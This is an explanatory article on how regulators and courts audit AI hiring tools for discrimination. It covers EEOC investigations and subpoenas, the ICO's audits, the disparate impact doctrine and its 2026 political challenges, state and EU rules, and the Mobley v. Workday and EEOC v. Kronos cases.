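# Regulatory Audits of AI Systems: What Reviewers Examine and When Outside Auditors Are Required

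## What a regulatory audit of an AI system is

A regulatory audit of an AI system is an examination, conducted by a public agency or required by law, of the system, its records and its results. These systems screen, score or rank people, such as applicants for jobs, loans or insurance. In the United States, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against workplace discrimination, reviews employers' hiring tools. In the United Kingdom, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, has audited companies that make such tools.

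Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define an audit as a systematic and independent evaluation on the basis of evidence, typically of whether something complies with a standard that existed beforehand. They keep this apart from transparency and explainability. An auditor can check a system that nobody can explain, as long as the documents, data and logs exist and the auditor can get at them. (A reviewer who knows who applied and who got through can count rejections without understanding a line of the code.)

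### One hiring tool from end to end

An employer that receives several thousand applications a year for customer-service jobs might buy software that sorts them by scoring CVs. The company that makes the software is the vendor, and the employer that uses it to decide about people is the deployer. The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) also covers tools that search databases for likely candidates, score interview answers, or rate people on how they play a game.

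The vendor starts with old applications and a record of how each one turned out. These are the training data, the examples from which the model's behaviour comes. If the records show only who got the job, the model will reproduce past recruiters' choices, including their prejudices, whereas a model trained on supervisors' ratings will reproduce the supervisors' judgments. So a reviewer could ask whose applications are in the data, where the vendor got them and what it counted as success. In the Brookings Institution's public conversation *AI in Employment and Hiring* (2023), Charlotte Burrows, then chair of the EEOC, described a failure at this stage. The résumés that went into a tool had no women's basketball, women's lacrosse or Smith College (a women's college) on them, and the tool then screened out the women.

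Next the vendor trains a model. A program adjusts numerical weights on features of the old applications until its scores match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. The resulting formula turns any new CV into a number, say from 0 to 100. A reviewer could examine which features count, how much they count, and whether the vendor ever tested the scores. The ICO found that many vendors monitored accuracy and bias, but that accuracy testing was lacking in some cases. Some vendors estimated applicants' gender or ethnicity, sometimes from only a name, and the ICO judged these estimates too inaccurate for monitoring bias. A model can still pick up an applicant's sex after the "sex" column is deleted from the training data, because a line about women's lacrosse carries much the same information. A variable that stands in for a protected trait in this way is called a proxy.

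The deployer then sets a cut-off, the score below which no recruiter will look at an application. This can matter as much as the model. Suppose that 90% of men and 85% of women score above 50, but only 20% of men and 10% of women score above 80. With a cut-off of 50, women advance at nearly the same rate as men, but raising it to 80 means they advance at half the men's rate, with no change to the model. US federal agencies addressed this problem in the Uniform Guidelines, their 1978 guidelines on hiring procedures. According to the EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on those guidelines, research that supports one passing score does not justify a substantially different one, or a ranking of everybody who passed. A reviewer could therefore ask who chose the cut-off of 80 and what evidence supports it.

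Last, a recruiter opens the shortlist, so on paper a human makes the decision. A reviewer could check the logs for how often the recruiter reads an application that the tool rejected, or overrules a score. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* draws on evidence from over 30 employers who volunteered to talk to the regulator between March 2025 and January 2026. Its key finding was that many employers with automated recruitment probably rely on decisions in which no human has a meaningful part (quoted in Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*).

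Two companies hold the evidence. The vendor has the training data and the model, and the deployer has the cut-off, the applicants and the hiring results. Neither can answer all of a reviewer's questions, and each has some reason to blame the other. The ICO found that some vendors had tried to pass all responsibility for compliance to the recruiters who used their tools, usually under vague contracts. Under the EEOC guide, an employer may use a procedure that someone else developed, but must show that using it for the particular job meets the Guidelines.

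### Two kinds of discrimination

A civil rights reviewer goes through this material in search of two things, which the law keeps separate.

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race, sex or age. The EEOC's first lawsuit over automated hiring, filed in 2022, was a disparate treatment case. According to TechTarget's *Feds look for AI fingerprints in HR job rejections*, the tutoring company iTutorGroup used software that automatically rejected applicants because of their age, and a settlement the next year provided $365,000 for the people it had turned away. Such a case is conceptually simple because the software's rule is most of the proof, if the reviewer can get access to it.

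Disparate impact means that a neutral practice harms one group more than another and the needs of the job do not justify it. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) gives an example from trucking. A company rejected women who applied to be drivers solely because of a test, and had no evidence that the test was related to driving a truck. Many of the women had already done the work successfully. The EEOC secured relief for them in 2021. The case did not involve AI, but a CV-scoring model used in place of the test would raise the same question of whether the needs of the job justify it.

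The idea goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971. *Statement of Carol Miaskoff, EEOC Office of Legal Counsel* (Miaskoff, 2007) describes the facts. In 1965 the power company stopped restricting Black workers to Labor, its lowest department, but began requiring a high-school diploma to transfer out of it. The company then added two aptitude tests on the day that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the federal ban on job discrimination, took effect. White workers did far better on these requirements. The Court held that the legality of the tests depended on whether they measured job performance.

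Machine-learned tools seem more likely to discriminate by impact than by treatment, since a model can lower an applicant's score for women's lacrosse without anyone writing a rule about women. Disparate impact is therefore the more important of the two ideas for AI, but its requirements are easy to overstate. Burrows writes that civil rights compliance requires AI in employment to be job-related. Under the EEOC guide, which is narrower, an employer needs evidence that a procedure is job-related only if the procedure works against some group. A tool that picked applicants at random would be useless, but on average it would advance every group at the same rate, so the Guidelines would not require an employer to show that it was job-related.

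Disparate impact is also under political attack. The US Justice Department has argued that the doctrine pushes employers to favour some groups over others, a claim Burrows disputes, and a proposal to rescind the EEOC's decades-old guidelines has gone to the White House for review, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports.

### Three events that share one name

"Audit" can mean an investigation that follows a complaint, an inspection that an agency can carry out without one, or a check that the law requires a company to buy from an outside auditor. These differ in what triggers them, who does the work, and how much a good result means.

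The EEOC normally investigates after a complaint. It does not approve or certify hiring tools before employers use them, so a vendor cannot truthfully advertise its product as "EEOC-approved." An employer also cannot get a tool cleared by sending in its research early. Under the EEOC guide, enforcement agencies look at such research only during an investigation or review, and only together with evidence of how the employer uses the procedure and how each group fares under it. They do not accept an unsupported assurance that a test is valid, even from a federal official.

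In a typical review, the officer first determines whether the employer's whole selection process harms a group, then which steps are responsible. For each of those steps, the officer asks for a validation study, which is research showing that the procedure is related to job performance. Specialists read the study, and the agency tells the employer what it found. In 2023 the EEOC illustrated the first step with an example involving an algorithm. NJBIA's *EEOC Issues Employer Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence in HR Tools* repeats the example, in which 80 white and 40 Black applicants take a personality test that an algorithm scores. Of these, 48 white applicants (60%) and 12 Black applicants (30%) advance, a difference that could be evidence of discrimination. The older guide uses the same figures and the same calculation in an example about ordinary hiring.

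Title VII lets the EEOC investigate only after a charge, which is a formal allegation of discrimination, as NT Lakis' *EEOC Commissioner Charges Increased Dramatically in FY 2022* explains. The charge must be filed by or on behalf of the injured person, or by an EEOC commissioner. Commissioners rarely file them. The EEOC's *Commissioner Charges* reports a median of 14.5 a year for fiscal years 2015 to 2024, far below 1% of all charges, with a low of 3 and a high of 35. Those commissioner charges led to eight lawsuits. After either kind of charge, the agency can request information, interview witnesses, visit the site and issue subpoenas.

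This arrangement suits AI badly because it relies on workers knowing what happened to them. People whom an automated system turns down often "have no idea", as Burrows said in the Brookings Institution conversation, so they do not file a charge. EEOC investigators were learning to ask about small clues, such as a rejection that arrived at two in the morning, five minutes after the application. *Using AI to Make Hiring Decisions?* (Newman, 2021) reports that by December 2020 ten US senators had asked the EEOC whether it could study hiring technologies without an individual charge, and whether it could demand the tools, algorithms and applicant data to run its own tests.

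The EEOC has since moved the other way. Its commissioners voted 2–1 in December 2026 to stop collecting the workforce demographic data that the agency had used for six decades to look for signs of discrimination (Hsu, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*). This removes one of the few ways to notice a pattern that no applicant has reported. The law firm Littler (2026) counted about 97 EEOC lawsuits on substantive issues in fiscal 2026, covering every kind of workplace discrimination, so any particular hiring tool is unlikely to be involved in one.

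An agency that can investigate without waiting for a complaint can find problems that applicants don't know about. The ICO audited makers of recruitment tools between August 2023 and May 2024 as part of its routine monitoring of the AI industry. It covered the same areas at each company, gave each one its own report, and made 296 recommendations in all. The companies accepted 97% of these in full and the rest in part. But the audits were consensual, so a vendor with something to hide could presumably have refused, and the results may make the industry look better than it is.

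Some laws require a company to hire an outside auditor even when no one has complained and no government inspector is involved. The main example in hiring is New York City's Local Law 144, which requires a bias audit of certain hiring tools. In the European Union, the AI Act requires some high-risk systems to be assessed by a "notified body", an independent organisation that a member state has designated to check compliance. The argument for using outside auditors is mostly about credibility. Verma and colleagues note that internal audits can help a company improve a product, but that the public does not regard them as independent, partly because companies rarely share the results. An outside auditor partly solves this problem, but the company still pays for the audit, which is a familiar problem in financial auditing.

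### Procedures, data and model

Audits also differ in what they touch, and this cuts across the question of who carries them out.

An audit of procedures examines the policies, contracts, risk assessments and staff training an organisation uses to run its AI. The ICO's audits were largely of this type, although they also covered training data, accuracy and bias. The auditors read policies, design documents and system specifications, and interviewed privacy and technical staff. The ICO does not list testing the tools with invented applicants among its methods.

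A data audit examines records, which may be the training data or the tool's actual decisions. For example, an EEOC officer may compare the rates at which different groups advance. Such an audit can show that women fare worse than men without showing why.

In an audit of the model, the auditor examines the system itself, either by sending it test inputs and studying the outputs or by inspecting its code and learned weights. The senators had this kind of audit in mind in 2020 when they asked about running tests on the tools.

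The three kinds of audit can reach different conclusions about the same product. In the example of the CV scorer with a cut-off of 80, the vendor may have an excellent written policy on bias and do well in an audit of procedures. A test of the model at a cut-off of 50 would show men and women advancing at nearly the same rate, but the employer's own records would show women advancing at half the rate of men. None of the auditors would have made a mistake, and the vendor could truthfully announce that its tool had passed two audits.

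A reader learns very little from being told only that someone has audited an AI system. To judge the audit, the reader needs to know what the reviewers inspected and how they checked the maker's claims. The reader also needs to know when the law requires an outside auditor and where even competent testing fails.

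## Which agencies review AI systems, and by what legal test

Whether a hiring tool violates Title VII depends on a three-step test that Congress wrote into the statute in 1991 (42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(k)). A reviewer's finding that the tool advances men at twice the rate of women does not by itself establish a violation.

1. The person complaining must show that the employer uses a particular practice, and that this practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
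2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer manages that, the complainant can still win by proposing an alternative that serves the employer's needs with less disparate impact, if the employer refuses to adopt it.

Nobody seriously disputes this outline. The Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the rest of the US government, sets out the same steps in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), but it wants each one read much more narrowly.

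The CV scorer with a cut-off of 80 passes 20% of men and 10% of women, so if 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, 200 men and 100 women get through. Women pass at half the rate of men, which fails the four-fifths rule, the agencies' rule of thumb for when to worry about a gap. A woman who complains would name the score and its cut-off as the practice, and would have to show that they caused the gap. The employer would need evidence that people who score above 80 do better at customer-service work. She could then propose a cut-off of 50, which 900 men and 850 women would pass. The employer would reply that its recruiters would have to read 1,750 applications instead of 300. One of the main disagreements is over how much extra cost an alternative may impose.

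Since 1991, the employer has had to prove that a practice has a business justification. Congress set this rule to override part of *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), in which the Supreme Court had required the worker to prove that the practice had none. So if nobody has checked whether a tool's scores relate to performance, the missing evidence weakens the employer's defense.

### The EEOC's change of course

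The EEOC used to be the main agency applying this test, but it has largely stopped. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, told federal agencies to deprioritise enforcement of disparate impact liability. The Justice Department quotes the order as saying that the doctrine creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes. This misdescribes the statute, since a difference in outcomes only gets the complainant through the first step, though answering a complaint can be expensive.

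The EEOC then ordered its staff to close pending disparate impact charges by 30 September 2025. It has also lost in-house statisticians, whose work such cases depend on. Closing a charge does not clear the employer. The worker receives a notice that allows a private lawsuit, but has to find a lawyer and evidence without the agency's help.

In February 2026 Andrea Lucas, the EEOC's chair, asked the Justice Department whether the disparate impact provisions were constitutional as the agency applied them. On 9 June the department answered that they were not. In October the commissioners voted to rescind the EEOC's 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records, which covered employers who screen applicants for a criminal history (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). The Justice Department's lawyers had singled out the EEOC's advice on background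 checks as an example of what was wrong with the agency's approach.

The vote in December 2026 to end the annual workforce reports is part of the same programme. Associated Press' *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement for companies to report demographic* (2026) reports that it affects tens of thousands of companies. Lucas argues that employers have used the figures to hire by race and sex, and that investigators can still subpoena data when they need it, as Hsu reports. Karla Gilbride, the EEOC's general counsel under President Biden, replies that the reports were a quick way to identify employers to look at. Both can be right, because the figures rarely proved discrimination by themselves, but a subpoena only helps an investigator who already suspects an employer.

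The Labor Department's Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP) had already lost much of its role in January 2025, when the president revoked the order that let it audit government contractors for race and sex discrimination without waiting for a complaint.

The federal government is therefore unlikely to do much for an applicant whose case consists of unequal pass rates. Disparate treatment is still illegal, including the use of software that rejects people for their age, as iTutorGroup's did. Lucas is particularly concerned about employers who disadvantage white people and men, so a vendor that changed its scores to help other groups might attract the EEOC's attention more easily than one that left a large gap in pass rates alone.

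### The Justice Department's argument

According to the Office of Legal Counsel, nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group. An employer that could be liable for the disparity alone would therefore have a strong reason to adjust its hiring until the racial numbers looked right, which would itself be racial discrimination. The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, and the Office argues that the government also may not pressure employers into doing so.

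The office's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven's fire department gave a promotion exam, white firefighters did better than the others, and the city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact claim. The Supreme Court ruled that this violated Title VII's ban on disparate treatment, because the city had no strong basis for expecting to lose such a claim. Justice Scalia wrote separately that the Court would sooner or later have to decide whether disparate impact law was compatible with equal protection.

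The office proposes a reading that it thinks would save the statute without ending the doctrine. Under this reading, disparate impact is a way to "smoke out" intentional discrimination that nobody can prove directly. The office relies on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court read a section of the Voting Rights Act in a similar way. Congress had prohibited certain discriminatory results, and the Court held that there is liability only when the circumstances strongly suggest intent.

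Each step of the Title VII test then becomes harder for the complainant. The complaint must contain facts showing that the practice itself, not an outside cause, produced the gap. "Business necessity" means that the practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose, and aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores count as job-related unless someone shows otherwise. Any alternative the complainant proposes must work as well for the employer, including on cost, and the employer wins if the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable.

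On this reading, the CV scorer would probably survive a challenge. Sorting applicants by software is rational, and a cut-off of 50 would fail as an alternative because somebody would have to read 1,450 more applications. A retrained model that was just as accurate, cost no more and had a smaller gap might still qualify as an alternative. But the office still allows liability for barriers with no plausible connection to the job, and its list of acceptable requirements does not include machine-learned scores. A reviewer who found that a model marked applicants down for playing women's lacrosse would have a decent argument for liability even under the narrow reading.

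The office objects that the Uniform Guidelines require far more than this. The Guidelines list between 19 and 34 "essential" items of documentation for a validation study, depending on its type. They also call for the employer to identify which part of its process causes the disparity, although the statute gives that job to the complainant. The office predicts that employers deterred by the expense will balance their numbers by race instead.

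### The replies, and where the Guidelines stand

Burrows rejects the argument about incentives, and her trucking case is a good example of what the doctrine's defenders want to keep. An investigator who started by presuming that tests are job-related would have had much less reason to ask whether the company's test had anything to do with driving a truck.

The office also has some difficulty reconciling its position with the text of the law. In *Griggs* (1971), the lower courts found no discriminatory intent behind Duke Power's tests, and the Supreme Court held that good intent did not make the tests lawful. The office answers that there was at least a serious risk of intent, given the company's history of segregation and the timing of the tests. The Court did not give that as its reason, though the point about Duke Power is fair.

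A presumption that tests are job-related is also hard to reconcile with a statute that requires the employer to prove that they are. The office describes the complainant's alternative as "equally effective", putting those words in square brackets because the provision does not contain them. It takes the phrase from *Wards Cove*, which quoted it from a 1988 opinion that lacked a majority. But Congress told courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before the *Wards Cove* decision.

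The worry about quotas is harder to dismiss, because equalising pass rates can be an easy way to avoid a validation study. The 1991 law bans the crudest method by forbidding employers to adjust test scores, or set different cut-offs, by race or sex. But software makes subtler methods easy. A vendor can train twenty versions of a model and sell the one with the smallest racial gap, and it is much less clear whether that counts legally as good practice or as a decision based on race.

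None of this has repealed anything yet. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinions guide the executive branch and do not bind courts, states or private parties. The office's opinion describes the Guidelines as still in effect. According to Law360, the proposal to rescind them had reached the White House by October 2026, which is an early stage of rulemaking. The EEOC adopted the Guidelines jointly with the Labor Department, the Justice Department and the Civil Service Commission in 1978.

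If the Guidelines are rescinded, the three-step test will remain because it is in the statute. Only Congress can remove it, or the Supreme Court if it accepts the constitutional argument. Judges would still have to decide what "job related" means. Some employers might prefer to keep the Guidelines, which are long and demanding but specify what evidence a company should collect.

### State agencies

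State civil rights laws apply regardless of the EEOC's priorities, and several states extended theirs to AI while the federal government was pulling back.

California's Civil Rights Department enforces rules that apply the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act to automated decision systems. Under these rules, which took effect in October 2025, whether an employer tested for bias is relevant to a discrimination claim. A vendor that screens applicants on an employer's behalf may also count as the employer's agent.

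In December 2025, New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights adopted detailed disparate impact rules that cover automated hiring tools. An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in effect since January 2026, prohibits employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, even if unintended, and from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected trait. It also requires them to tell people when they use AI in employment decisions.

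Texas's AI act, also in force since January 2026, takes nearly the opposite approach. It prohibits developing or deploying a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and states that a disparate impact is not enough by itself to prove that intent. Only the attorney general can enforce the act. Pass rates that would require an employer to defend its system in New Jersey would not by themselves breach the Texas act, although Title VII applies in both states.

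Colorado's current requirements are the hardest to determine. In 2024 its legislature passed a broad law that would have required vendors and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and the attorney general would have enforced it. In 2025 the legislature postponed the start date from February to the end of June 2026, and debate over the law's contents continued. The 2024 text is therefore an unreliable guide to what the state requires now.

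### European authorities

European Union law has its own version of disparate impact, called indirect discrimination. A neutral practice is unlawful if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can show that it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. This is close to the American test but combines its last two steps, because a practice is hardly necessary if a less harmful one would work as well.

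Equality bodies are one of two kinds of public body that can review an AI system under EU law. They are national institutions that help victims of discrimination, and in some countries they also decide complaints. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's advertising algorithm had discriminated by sex in choosing which Facebook users saw job adverts. The institute's rulings are not binding, a common weakness among equality bodies. EU directives gave member states until June 2026 to guarantee these bodies minimum powers and resources, including the power to investigate suspected discrimination.

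Market surveillance authorities, which come from product safety law, check whether goods on sale meet the rules. The AI Act gives them the same job for AI systems, including the hiring tools it classes as high-risk. They check whether the vendor and the deployer met their duties on matters such as data, documentation and human oversight. A tool could meet all of these requirements and still discriminate when a particular employer uses it. The act partly connects these authorities with equality bodies, which can request the documentation that companies must keep under the act and, if that is not enough, ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system.

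The EU AI Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for its duties on hiring tools, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

### Mobley v. Workday

Now that the EEOC has mostly withdrawn from this area, the most important American test of an AI hiring tool is a private lawsuit. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and that every employer turned him down. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m. Another was for a job much like the one he was already doing as a contractor for the same company.

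The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) rejected Workday's first defence, that it only sells software. Title VII and the laws on age and disability count "any agent" of an employer as an employer. Judge Rita Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers hand over a traditional part of hiring to it, such as rejecting candidates.

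She asked Workday's lawyer to suppose that a vendor deliberately sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and that the employers using it don't know this. The lawyer accepted that the employers could be liable for intentional discrimination only if they knew, so nobody would be liable for it unless the vendor was.

The judge said that the maker of a spreadsheet program would not be an employer's agent if the employer used the program to sort applicants by birth date and drop everyone over 40, because the program takes no part in choosing whom to hire. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools do help make that choice.

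The judge dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday was an employment agency, because it does not find workers for employers. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool harms a group is not the same as intending the harm. The disparate impact claims survived on fairly limited facts: a large number of rejections across many industries, the odd hours at which they came, and allegations about biased training data. The Office of Legal Counsel wants a stricter standard for complaints under Title VII, which this complaint might not have met.

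In May 2025 the judge allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective, which applicants aged 40 and over can join. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) reports that she applied the spreadsheet limit again, so the collective includes only people whose applications went through Workday's own AI and excludes anyone screened out by criteria the employer chose. In June 2026 she also allowed claims under California's civil rights law to proceed. Workday is directly liable under that law for its own part in the screening, whether or not its customers are also liable, according to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood).

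The age claim is now the largest part of the case, and it is somewhat separate from the dispute over Title VII. The Office of Legal Counsel expressly left the age law out of its opinion. But two federal appeals courts in other circuits have held that only employees, not applicants, can bring disparate impact claims under that law. Judge Lin disagrees, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal the question immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A later appeal could still defeat the age claim.

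Plaintiffs in a lawsuit have a right to demand evidence, so private litigation can stand in for an agency's review. In this case the results have been mixed. The plaintiffs asked for Workday's own bias tests, and in May 2026 a magistrate judge refused. Maatman, Brown and Underwood give the reasons in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*: Workday's lawyers had chosen the data, the purpose was legal advice, and the company had not submitted the data to a regulator. Workday had stated in a public fact sheet that it tests for bias, but the judge held that mentioning the tests did not waive the privilege. A vendor can therefore advertise its testing and keep the results secret. These lawyers advise companies to run bias tests under legal counsel for this reason, so agencies should expect the same obstacle.

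The plaintiffs also wanted the records of people who had applied to Workday's customers. The magistrate judge held that they had not shown that Workday controls those records. Meanwhile, some employers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. Judge Lin asked for a second look at whether Workday at least possesses the data, since it is stored on the company's servers. Strydom reports that the answer in July 2026 was again no, because the records are in password-protected customer accounts that Workday's contracts forbid it to open freely.

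Workday did have to give the plaintiffs its own workforce reports and OFCCP documents, because it uses the same tools on its own applicants and the figures might show what it knew about disparities. The EEOC has just voted to abolish this type of workforce report, so future plaintiffs may have none to request. According to HR Dive, the court also arranged for Workday to give an outside administrator a list of the employers that had switched on its AI features, which the administrator would use to check who could join the age claim. The plaintiffs had asked for a list of all Workday's customers.

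In September 2026, the plaintiffs suing Workday asked the judge to certify class actions covering race, sex, age and disability. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers.

Workday filed its reply on 10 November and asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday argues that, for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. It adds that the plaintiffs describe the same result, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that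 had not.

That comparison is weaker than it sounds. Applicants get about one offer for every 13 applications, so most people are rejected by most employers, with or without AI. A tool could substantially cut older applicants' chances, and their individual stories would look much the same. To detect the difference, the plaintiffs would need the pass rates of older and younger applicants at many employers, which they do not have. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained does not include it. Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and the court has not yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate against anyone.

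## How agencies obtain evidence and what they ask for

The plaintiffs suing Workday have spent more than three years in court without obtaining the pass rates of older and younger applicants. An EEOC investigator can demand such figures before anyone has sued, without having to show that the complaint is likely to succeed. But under Title VII the investigator needs a charge to begin, and its contents limit what evidence the investigator can get.

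### From charge to subpoena

Suppose the CV scorer rejects a woman and she files a charge of sex discrimination against the employer. The EEOC's *What You Can Expect After a Charge is Filed* describes the next steps. The agency notifies the employer within 10 days and may offer both sides mediation. If they don't settle, the investigator can ask the employer for a position statement, which gives its account and any legal defences. The EEOC will send the applicant a copy on request, without confidential material, and she has 20 days to respond.

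The position statement can matter a great deal in a case about software because it may be the first document in which anyone mentions that a program scored the applicant.

The investigator can then send a request for information, which for the CV scorer might cover everyone's scores, the cut-off and the contract with the vendor. They may also visit the workplace and interview staff. The employer's representative can usually sit in on interviews with managers, but the investigator can talk to other employees without the employer's permission, such as a recruiter who works from the shortlist every day and could say whether anyone opens the rejected applications. In 2023 the EEOC took about 11 months on average to investigate and resolve a charge.

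If a company refuses to provide evidence, the EEOC can issue a subpoena. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Access to and production of evidence; testimony of witnesses; procedure and authority* (2020), any commissioner or district director can sign one. It can require testimony, documents, or access to evidence for copying. It covers records "in the possession or under the control" of the recipient, which can be a company not accused of anything, such as a vendor. The vendor may well argue, as Workday has, that it does not control its customers' records, so an investigator would do better to subpoena the vendor and the employer separately.

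Under Title VII and the disability law, the recipient has five working days to ask the EEOC to withdraw or change the subpoena, and must object to it item by item. Some courts are strict about this. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Seventh Circuit Strictly Enforces Five-Day Period to Contest EEOC Subpoena* describes what happened to the staffing company Aerotek, which missed the deadline and had no excuse. The court made it comply in full, although it had already produced almost 13,000 pages. (The EEOC had taken about 70 working days to turn down Aerotek's petition.)

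To enforce a subpoena, the EEOC has to ask a federal district court to order the company to comply. Littler counted at least a dozen such actions in fiscal 2026. The low number could mean that most companies comply or negotiate, or that the agency often gives up.

In *McLane Co., Inc. v. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* (2017), the U.S. Supreme Court explained what a judge must check before enforcing a subpoena from the commission. The charge must be valid and the material must be relevant, which includes "virtually any material that might cast light on the allegations". The judge should then enforce the subpoena unless it is too vague, has an improper purpose or is unduly burdensome. The judge does not assess the strength of the complaint.

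McLane, a supply-chain company, fired a woman who failed a physical test three times after returning from maternity leave. It gave the EEOC an anonymous list of test takers with their sex, job and score, but refused to provide names and contact details. The trial judge sided with the company, reasoning that a person's name could not show whether the test discriminated. Names would add nothing to the statistics, but an investigator may want them in order to call the people who failed. An appeals court reversed the decision, but the Supreme Court ruled that appeals courts should normally defer to the trial judge on such questions and sent the case back. The appeals court ruled for the EEOC again, so the trial judge's view carries a lot of weight but is not always final.

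### EEOC v. Kronos

The EEOC's best-known attempt to get evidence from a test vendor began with one applicant at a supermarket. Judge Chagares (2010) gives the facts in *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Kronos Incorporated*, an opinion for the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania.

Vicky Sandy, who has hearing and speech impairments, applied in May 2007 to work as a cashier, bagger and stocker at a Kroger store in West Virginia. She took a Kronos test that asked how far she agreed with 50 statements, such as "You are always cheerful", and scored 40%. Her application summary described her as less likely to "listen carefully, understand and remember" and advised the interviewer to listen for clear enunciation. Sandy's charge alleged that a manager had told her she would not be a good fit because of the way she spoke.

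Kroger admitted in its position statement that it had relied at least partly on the test. The EEOC asked for studies of the test's validity, and Kroger replied without sending any. The agency was not sure that Kroger had access to them, so in March 2008 it subpoenaed Kronos.

The EEOC then widened the investigation to all of Kroger's US stores. It widened it again, to race, after finding an article co-written by a Kronos employee which indicated that minority applicants had done worse on the test at a large retailer. A new subpoena told Kronos to produce:

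- all validation studies and related data for the tests Kroger had bought
- the user's manual and instructions
- all documents and data about Kroger, including the scores of individual test-takers
- any analysis of adverse impact by disability or race
- all job analyses, which set out what a job involves, for any position at Kroger
- a catalogue of every test that Kronos sold, a demand the EEOC later dropped

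Kronos objected that much of this was irrelevant and that it included trade secrets. The trial judge called the subpoena's scope "breathtaking" and narrowed it to three jobs in West Virginia over 17 months. Under that order, Kronos would have had to produce only the validation work it had done specifically for Kroger.

The Third Circuit removed these limits. Kroger used the test nationwide and for every retail position, so the EEOC could compare Sandy's case with results from other states and jobs. Research for another customer could still help show whether the test was valid or disadvantaged disabled people. The EEOC could also obtain manuals that Kroger had never received. This reasoning applies well to machine-learned tools, because a vendor may sell much the same model to hundreds of employers, and a single employer may have too few applicants from some groups to reveal a pattern.

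The court refused the EEOC's demand for material on race. Sandy was a white woman complaining of disability discrimination, and the judges called the request a "fishing expedition". The EEOC had argued that the test might be a common source of both kinds of discrimination. That suspicion was reasonable, since one bad test can harm several groups, but accepting it as grounds for the demand could have turned almost any charge about a test into an unlimited investigation. The court pointed out that an EEOC commissioner could instead file a charge about race.

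The case came back two years later because the trial judge had imposed new limits. Kronos had to produce research done for other customers only if it had "relied upon" that research in creating or implementing Kroger's test and the research concerned disability. *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Kronos Incorporated* (Chagares, 2012) struck out both conditions. Kronos had argued that nobody had to validate the test for disabled applicants because the Uniform Guidelines do not apply to disability. The court agreed that there was no such duty, but the EEOC was asking only for existing studies. Kronos's lawyer conceded that validation studies generally test whether scores predict performance and are not aimed at a particular group.

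The EEOC requested a correction to a sentence in the 2012 opinion that said the agency must show that a test is unrelated to the job. The Third Circuit replaced the sentence that November in an order in *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Kronos Incorporated* (2012). Under the new wording, the EEOC must investigate whether a test screens out disabled applicants, and "can" investigate whether it is job-related. The change matters because the disability law, like Title VII, requires the employer to justify the test. If the agency had to prove that a test was unrelated to the job, a vendor that had never studied its product would be in a stronger position than one that had.

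### Trade secrets and costs

Kronos feared that a leak would make its test worthless to customers and help its competitors. The EEOC replied that federal law already forbids its staff to disclose trade secrets or, until formal proceedings begin, to publish what they learn in an investigation. Chagares still accepted that Kronos could have a confidentiality order. The EEOC had already agreed not to show the material to Sandy during the investigation, and said it would not object if Kronos redacted its other customers' names.

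But the court rejected several protections that the trial judge had granted. The judge had limited the EEOC to using the documents for Sandy's charge, and the court struck out that limit because the agency does not have to ignore other violations it finds. The judge had also let Kronos block the release of any document under freedom of information law. The court objected that some of the material might not be secret, though it left room for a narrower rule. An earlier version of the order had required the EEOC to destroy its own notes after the investigation, and the court warned in 2010 that this could conflict with federal records law.

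Trade secrecy therefore affected how the EEOC could use the evidence, but did not stop it from getting the evidence. The court did not have to decide whether the EEOC could obtain source code or learned weights, because the agency had not specifically asked for them. A vendor would no doubt fight harder over those than over a manual.

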